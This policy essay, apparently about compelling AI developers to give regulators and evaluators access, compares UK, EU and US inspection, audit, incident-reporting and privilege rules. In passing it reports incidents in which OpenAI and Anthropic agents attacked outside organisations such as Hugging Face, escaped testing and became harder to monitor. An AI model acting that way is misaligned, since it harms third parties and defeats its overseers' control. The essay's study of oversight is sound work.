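*Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, Section 166* (2000) is probably the best model for AI. It applies when a regulator "has required or could require" information on a matter, so the regulator doesn't have to suspect wrongdoing. The regulator approves or appoints the expert who writes the report. LexisNexis' *Reports by skilled persons* notes that the firm pays and that both UK financial regulators use the power regularly. The FCA alone has typically commissioned several dozen reports a year. An AI regulator with few engineers could similarly make a developer pay for a review by an evaluator it had approved. The developer could not choose a friendlier evaluator or end the work after a bad result.

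Workplace inspections have a good rule for preventing company lawyers from sitting in on employee interviews uninvited. The employee chooses one companion, and anyone else needs the inspector's permission to attend. Inspectors can also order a company to leave part of a site undisturbed, which for an AI incident would mean preserving the model and its logs.

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, has powers suited to software. It can require a company to generate information the company does not already have, and to let officials watch remotely while the company tests an algorithm.

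The American nuclear rule, 10 CFR 50.70, defines employee-like access far more firmly than OpenAI's agreements do. Resident inspectors work at the plant full-time and have "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. The rule works partly because a plant needs a licence to run. AI developers generally need no licence to train or use a model, so a regulator has less leverage over them.

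### Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the EU AI Act

The Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models. Its powers run from informal talks to fines.

1. The AI Office can open a structured dialogue with the developer. The European Commission calls technical compliance talks its "first tool of choice" and says it may use formal powers where they are not sufficient.
2. Under *Article 91*, the Commission can request the documentation that the Act requires, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must give a purpose, a deadline and the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
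3. Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting the board of member states' representatives. If the aim is to check compliance, the information from Article 91 must have proved insufficient. If the aim is to investigate systemic risk, that condition does not apply. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work.
4. Under *Article 93*, the Commission can tell the developer to comply with the Act or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also require measures to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern.
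5. Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could therefore owe up to €900 million. Refusing information or access is a ground for a fine, as is breaking the Act's other rules. The developer has a right to respond first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

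Article 92 mentions only access through interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, is much more specific and lets the Commission ask for the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. This may include every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logging that would show what evaluators looked at, which goes further than asking a security team to keep those logs private.

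The regulation's rules on experts may be harder to apply. The Commission must consider whether an expert has had a contract with any provider in at least the past 12 months. That is sensible, but most organisations that know how to test frontier models learned by working with developers. A recent contract does not automatically exclude them, so the Commission will have to weigh independence against experience in each case.

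More seriously, these articles do not let officials enter a developer's offices or question a particular engineer. Under Article 91, the company answers through its authorised representatives or lawyers. The Commission could obtain a written statement that no grader saw the chain of thought, but it could not compel an engineer who remembers otherwise to say so. The AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool, which may help a little.

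### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests, but dates them to 1 September. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

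The Commission then sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, says that the AI Office had judged the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says that the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

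By early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. If the Commission finds an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage, the July regulation lets it order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings.

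Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the main legal question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. The Act exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during testing. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the law reaches. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That argument seems reasonable if a developer later sold a model whose behaviour it had not properly examined. It is weaker if the company never placed the model on the European market, and the Commission has declined to say which versions were available there.

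Uuk also describes an open letter from civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. They want the EU to develop the ability to verify developers' claims, because the most demanding duties still depend on self-declarations. They have identified a real problem with Article 91, since a fine for a misleading answer deters lying only if someone can discover the lie.

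### Audits and incident reports under American state law

From 2028, the auditors that Illinois' SB 315 requires each year could demand the alarm log that a developer refused to show a contracted reviewer, if they reasonably needed it for their work. But in the text Charnock and colleagues quote, the auditors assess whether the developer meets the law's requirements, such as publishing a safety framework that describes its use of outside assessors. A developer could therefore pass the audit with a weak framework, as long as it followed that framework.

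California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York within 72 hours. The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. Goyal and colleagues point out that the attack on Hugging Face did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53. Under that law, a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring also counts if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, unless it happens during a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

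SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Officials could learn of a problem from these summaries before it causes harm. But the developer writes both the assessment and the summary, so officials would have little to check them against.

### The proposed FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925 in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and two kinds of outside review. The larger developers would need both kinds of review.

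| | Compliance audit | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years |
| Main question | Did the developer follow its own safety framework? | Are the framework and safeguards adequate? |
| Reviewer | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | An organisation that the Under Secretary has licensed |
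| Frequency | Every year | Continuous, with a report at least every six months |
| Access | Materials, records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the audit | The same for the assessment, without redactions |
| Security restrictions | The developer may limit note-taking and copying, and require the auditor to work on its premises | Reasonable rules, narrowly tailored to protect secrets |

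Verification would fix several weaknesses of the voluntary agreements. The verifier would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not remove a finding before the government saw it. The report would have to describe any important limits on access. After a serious incident, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment, much as British financial regulators order skilled-person reports. A developer that refused access could owe up to $1 million per violation per day.

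Under the bill, loss of control is a critical safety incident even if it injures no one. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that it had lost control of its agents. The developer would still write the report itself, but officials could use it to decide whether to order an assessment.

Other parts of the bill are weaker. The bill treats a safeguard as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a developer that made optimistic predictions about curing diseases could justify a great deal of danger. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Under Secretary could raise this threshold but not lower it, even though a dangerous model might need less computation as training methods improve.

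According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill would also stop states from imposing their own requirements for frontier AI transparency, audits and incident reporting, and is aimed at the laws in California, New York and Illinois. One strong federal system would be easier to follow than three state laws. But if the department licensed poor verifiers or rarely ordered assessments, states could not make up for it with their own requirements.

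LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and records the bill's referral to two House committees on 23 July. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

### Export controls and lawsuits

A government without direct inspection powers can sometimes get information through other laws. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. A company forced to withdraw its best products has a strong reason to show officials anything that might help restore them. Conner, in Lawfare, describes the administration's approach as a de facto licensing system. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited its release of GPT-5.6.

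Export law can compel disclosure quickly, but it is a poor substitute for a safety review. It concerns who may receive a technology and the risk to national security or foreign policy. It does not specify which training records or staff a safety reviewer should see, and the government need not publish what it learns. The threat of using export law can also make companies agree to nominally voluntary requests, without the safeguards of a formal demand.

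California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times reports in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) that the state calls the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If the case survives early challenges, the state can use the discovery process to demand documents and question witnesses under oath. It could ask for the warnings about monitoring that employees reportedly gave executives, and question those executives about them.

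Discovery in a lawsuit can reach evidence that no voluntary reviewer has seen, but only if it is relevant to the claims. It is also slow, as the long fight over ChatGPT logs shows. Protective orders can keep the documents secret, and the parties may settle before a trial makes any of them public. A lawsuit is therefore useful for investigating a serious incident, but reviewers cannot use one to check a safety case before release.

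### Privilege and 12 U.S.C. 1828(x)

Showing legal advice to a regulator can waive privilege, just as showing it to a private reviewer can. If a developer gives a regulator its lawyers' memo about whether gaps in its monitoring break the law, it may have to give the memo to anyone who later sues. Most American federal appeals courts that have considered the question have rejected "selective waiver", which would let the developer share the memo with a regulator and still withhold it from others. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, rejected it in 2012. A developer's lawyers therefore have good reason to advise against sharing the memo.

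In 2006, Congress provided that a bank that gives privileged information to a banking supervisor in the course of supervision does not waive the privilege against anyone else (12 U.S.C. 1828(x)). If an examiner reads a privileged memo in March and a customer sues in June, the bank can still refuse to give the memo to the customer. The protection covers information given to federal and state bank supervisors, foreign banking authorities and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

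The statute does not stop the supervisor from using the memo against the bank. It also does not require a bank to hand over privileged documents, and lawyers disagree about whether supervisors can insist on them. The statute does not cover the Commerce Department, the EU's AI Office or a private evaluator. Congress could write a similar rule for AI in a paragraph. That rule should cover licensed verifiers, because they would read more of a developer's documents than most officials would. The FRONTIER Act would exempt verifiers' reports from freedom-of-information requests, but that alone would not protect privilege in a lawsuit.

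In competition cases, the EU's courts do not extend legal privilege to a company's communications with its in-house lawyers. If they take the same approach to the AI Act, a developer might have to give EU regulators an internal legal memo that it could withhold in California.

### Self-incrimination, searches and secrecy

In the United States, a person can refuse to give answers that might incriminate them, but a company cannot. An engineer could therefore decline to testify about deleting test logs, but the company would still have to produce any remaining logs. EU competition law lets the Commission demand facts and documents from a company, but not a confession that it broke the law. A well-drafted request to an AI developer would cover which graders received the chain of thought and when, not whether the developer had trained its model improperly.

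British law often compels people to answer questions and then restricts how their answers can be used. This suits safety investigations, where learning what happened can matter more than punishing the person who describes it. The arrangement can complicate a later prosecution, so inspectors who suspect a particular person of a crime usually question them under caution instead, with a right to stay silent.

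The Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches also limits American inspectors. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that workplace inspectors need a warrant if a company refuses them entry. They can get one by showing that they chose the site under a neutral inspection plan, even if they have no evidence of a violation there. The Court allows inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries, such as firearms and mining, but in 2015 it called this exception narrow. A law creating AI inspectors should therefore provide for warrants and let companies challenge document demands before a judge.

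Officials must protect the confidential information they collect. In Britain, financial regulators' staff commit a crime if they disclose such information without permission or a legal basis, and American law similarly punishes federal employees who reveal trade secrets. Under the EU's July regulation, a company accused of a breach can see the evidence against it, but normally only named outside lawyers and experts can read other parties' secrets in full. These rules make it easier to demand sensitive records, but they also mean that a regulator may know about a danger for years without telling the public.

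### Compulsion compared with consent

The strongest argument for compulsion is that it covers companies that would rather not take part. Four developers joined METR's exercise in early 2026, while the Commission's first requests reportedly went to more than 30 companies. But compulsion works less well against a company with little to lose in the country concerned. In October 2025 Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring its information requests, and 4chan's lawyers said it would not pay. Major AI developers sell widely in Europe, so they would find the Commission much harder to ignore.

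A company compelled by law to answer may still answer inaccurately or selectively. In March 2025 Ofcom fined the company behind OnlyFans £1.05 million, under an earlier law, for inaccurate answers about its age checks. The company had said that its software challenged anyone who looked younger than 23, but the real setting was 20. Ofcom learned of the error when the company corrected it. The threat of fines also encourages lawyers to answer only the exact question. Voluntary answers can be just as selective, though. OpenAI left the employees' warnings out of its August reply to Congress.

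Voluntary access has so far produced public findings faster than legal compulsion. METR and Redwood's investigators reached OpenAI's offices on 29 July, before the Commission's enforcement powers began, and published their findings by the end of August. The Commission had reached no public conclusion by early December, partly because its office is new and has to respect certain rights. The delay comes more from having nobody on site than from using compulsion, since a resident inspector would have been there from the start.

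Regulators with ample powers have also failed to understand what they saw. American financial regulators investigated the investment manager Bernard Madoff several times before his fraud collapsed in 2008. In 2006 he gave investigators an account number at the clearing house that would have held his clients' securities. Checking the account would have shown that he was not making the trades he claimed, but the investigators never did so.

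At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, acid ate a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid. When workers found it in 2002, only a thin inner lining held back the pressure. Resident inspectors had been at the plant throughout. The Government Accountability Office later concluded that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission should have identified and prevented the corrosion. Some of the agency's staff had seen signs of it without recognising what they meant. The plant's owner had also misled the agency about the lid's condition, but inspectors with employee-like access could have checked it themselves.

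Supervision of Silicon Valley Bank failed in a different way, because supervisors did find many of the problems. When the bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as it grew, and had not acted forcefully enough on those they identified. The warnings were confidential, so most depositors learned of them only after the collapse. An AI regulator could fail in the same way if it kept sending a developer questions about a weak monitor while the developer kept releasing new models.

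Expertise is the best reason to keep outside evaluators involved even where a regulator has strong powers. People who test models every month are more likely to notice a strange transcript than an official who sees one developer's records a few times a year. The regulator can also help evaluators when a developer refuses their requests. Transluce plans to publish which of its requests OpenAI declines, and the AI Office could use that list to decide what to demand under Article 91.
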